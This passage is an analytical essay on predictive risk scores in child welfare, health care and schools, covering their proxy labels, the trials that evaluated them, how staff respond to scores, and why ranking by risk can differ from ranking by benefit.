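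The county's default rule, under which the software selects the highest-scoring reports for investigation unless a supervisor objects, may have mattered more than the score. The gap in investigations narrowed most for those reports, falling by 6 points, or 65%, and staying lower. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool but then partly returned.

To check whether children were better off, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. They treated screening out a report as wrong if the county placed a child from that report in foster care within six months. They treated an investigation as unnecessary if no placement followed within six months or, in an alternative version, if the investigator confirmed no allegation. The table shows each as a share of all reports that staff could screen out.

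| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then placed | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, not placed | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer for both groups. Among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, the share of unnecessary investigations rose over the same period, so a general trend does not explain its fall among other reports. The same check is not possible for screened-out reports, because staff cannot screen out abuse reports.

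The bigger difficulty is that these are mistakes in predicting removal, the outcome the tool was trained on. If the tool directs investigations to families whose children are likely to be removed, fewer of those children will be screened out, even if removal is a poor measure of danger. A decision to close a report counts as correct if the child is later hurt but nobody finds out. An investigation that brings a family the help it needs counts as unnecessary if the child can then stay at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that such an investigation may have helped.

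Official evaluations have used similar measures. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted decisions to investigate as accurate if the county took further action, and decisions to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By that definition, caseworkers who intervene too readily make the tool look more accurate. Allegheny County's 2024 evaluation hoped to find further action for a larger share of investigated children and fewer removals within six months. A removal is one kind of further action, so it could count both for and against the tool.

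The broadest study, Eiermann (2024), is less favourable. It used more than a million investigations in 121 US counties to estimate the effects of adopting risk tools. With the tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor and high-risk children. The tools did not reduce the chance that the agency would confirm maltreatment again, and their effects varied between counties. Many of these tools guide investigators after a report has been screened in, so the study does not directly test hotline scores. Its outcome, confirmed maltreatment, also depends on the judgement of the investigators the tools are meant to influence. The study therefore gives reason to doubt the tools' benefits, but it does not contradict the fall in the harm index in Colorado.

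### More admissions after a score for admissions

The PRISMATIC trial in Wales tested software that showed general practices each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Researchers evaluated the risk score by its effect on emergency admissions, the same outcome it predicted. The trial's 32 practices, with 230,099 patients, received the software at randomly chosen times, so researchers could compare practices that had it with practices still waiting for it.

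The software was meant to help doctors keep people out of hospital, but after practices got it, emergency admissions, emergency department visits and health service costs all rose slightly. Admissions rose by about 1%, visits by about 3%, and costs by £76 per patient.

One plausible explanation is that a doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk looks more closely, finds a problem and sends the patient to hospital. Some of those admissions may have been worthwhile, so more admissions could mean better care. Another is that the score identified patients whose admissions nobody could have prevented.

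During the trial, a new payment scheme began rewarding Welsh practices for identifying patients at high risk of admission. If practices used the software mainly to list these patients for payment, the trial tested a score combined with an administrative task, and a practice that used the score to plan care might have done better. The scheme also gave practices still waiting for the software a reason to find the same patients by other means, which would make any effect of the software harder to detect. But it is hard to see how that alone would turn a real reduction in admissions into an increase.

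An evaluator who relied on the score's accuracy would have missed all this. Public agencies that use similar scores should track deaths and patients' reports of their health as well as admissions, because a change in admissions alone cannot show whether patients are better or worse off.

### Why staff who discount a score can still benefit from it

Scores can have little effect on decisions even when staff are willing to use them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The teams could see a placement score for a randomly chosen subset of the reports. The score was built by the same research centre as Allegheny's tool.

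The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually said this was because the model relied too much on old records and had no information about the current situation. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score, and they found no principled opposition to the tool.

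This way of using a score makes sense when its label is a proxy. A family may score 19 because of events eight years ago. If a worker has just heard that the mother is now sober and the violent partner has left, the worker has good reason to think the score is too high. The score is trained to predict placement, and the worker does not have to treat it as a measure of danger. Workers in the larger Colorado trial also knew what the score predicted and which information it used. A worker who believes a placement score measures harm directly would find it harder to know when to discount the score.

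However, staff discretion does not reliably make up for a bad label. The doctors in the Obermeyer audit hardly corrected for the bias in the spending score. Workers can also discount a score when it is right, especially if it contradicts a strong first impression. They may be as sceptical of the high rating an American tool gives a family with a long history as of the low rating the Danish tool gave a neglected two-year-old, though only the low rating deserves scepticism.

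The transcripts show two changed decisions in 207 reports, which seems too few to explain the one-fifth reduction in hospital visits for injuries in the larger trial. But a score can influence a decision without anyone saying so. If it prompts a team to ask about the other children in the home, the answer may decide the case, and the transcript will record the answer as the reason. The transcripts also date from soon after the Douglas County tool was introduced, when staff may have been warier of it.

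Elsewhere, the effect of a score shrank after the first few months as staff got used to it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. They compared about 130,000 records of children in reports from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a milder form of assessment, but their decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. Since the study measured mainly what the agency did, it cannot show whether the children it did not investigate were safe. But it suggests that a trial of about a year may overstate a score's long-term effect.

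Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the score worked partly by reminding teams to consider a family's history, whatever number it showed. If so, a score trained to predict repeat reports, or even a one-page summary of the family's record, might have reduced harm just as much. To find out, an agency would have to give some teams a placement score, others a score trained on a different label, and others only the summary. The Colorado and Northampton trials compared a placement score only with no score, so they cannot show whether placement is the best label.

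### Why the people at highest risk may not benefit most

Grimon and Mills suspect that teams used the score to find children an investigation would help, rather than simply those in greatest danger. Among children with the highest scores, 30% had been investigated in the previous year and many had open cases, so another investigation might add little for them even if they were in great danger.

An accurate label for harm would not solve this problem. For a family with recorded facts x, let r(x) be the probability of harm without a visit and p(x) the share of that harm that a visit would prevent. The benefit of a visit is then

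benefit(x) = r(x) · p(x)

At best, a preventive risk score estimates the risk r(x). Suppose an agency knows r(x) exactly for three groups of families and can make 100 visits.

| | Long-standing problems | New crisis | Minor concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed without a visit | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Harmed with a visit | 46 | 10 | 4 |
| Harm prevented by visiting everyone | 4 | 15 | 1 |

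Ranking families by a perfect risk score would send all 100 visits to those with long-standing problems and prevent harm in four of them. Choosing families at random would prevent harm in between six and seven on average, and visiting the families in a new crisis would prevent it in 15.

This happens because a visit prevents 60% of the harm in the new-crisis group but only 8% in the group with long-standing problems. If visits prevented the same share of harm in every group, ranking by risk would be right. Families with long-standing problems have twice the risk of the new-crisis group, so even if visits were less effective for them, they would benefit more and should come first as long as visits prevented more than 30% of their harm. Ranking by risk is a reasonable starting point when an agency has no reason to think its help is much less effective for some families than for others.

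Measuring benefit takes far more data than measuring risk. To estimate a 50% risk to within four percentage points, an agency needs records of about 600 families. To have an 80% chance of detecting that visits cut the risk from 50% to 46%, it needs about 4,900 families, half of them randomly assigned to receive visits. It would need that many in each group it wanted a separate estimate for. Estimating benefits for a few broad groups is therefore more realistic than estimating them for each family, and staff can be left to judge individual cases.

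An agency that ranks families by how much a visit would help them still needs an outcome that reflects what the visit is meant to prevent. If it measures benefit by the fall in repeat reports, it will favour families for whom a visit leads to fewer reports, including those whose children go into foster care. If it counts removals as harm, it may conclude that visits do damage, because visits uncover problems that lead to removal.

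### Wisconsin's dropout score

Wisconsin's early warning system for schools used a sound label, but no clear benefit followed. It predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate on time. Schools record who graduates, so the label is much closer to the intended harm than a removal or a medical bill is.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that the system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. They then compared pupils with scores just above and below the cut-offs between risk categories, who should have been nearly identical apart from their risk label. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

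The study cannot show that the system picked the wrong pupils. Teachers may already have known who was struggling, in which case accurate warnings would have added little. Or schools may have had no tutors or counsellors to spare, in which case no ranking, by risk or by benefit, would have kept many more pupils in school. The successful programme at Georgia State University used students' data to identify problems and also gave them advisers.

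Perdomo and colleagues think Wisconsin could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools instead of individual pupils, because a pupil's chance of graduating depends heavily on the school and district. A state could choose the schools using graduation rates it already publishes. They propose that it use the money saved on prediction to hire more teachers in the schools with the lowest graduation rates.
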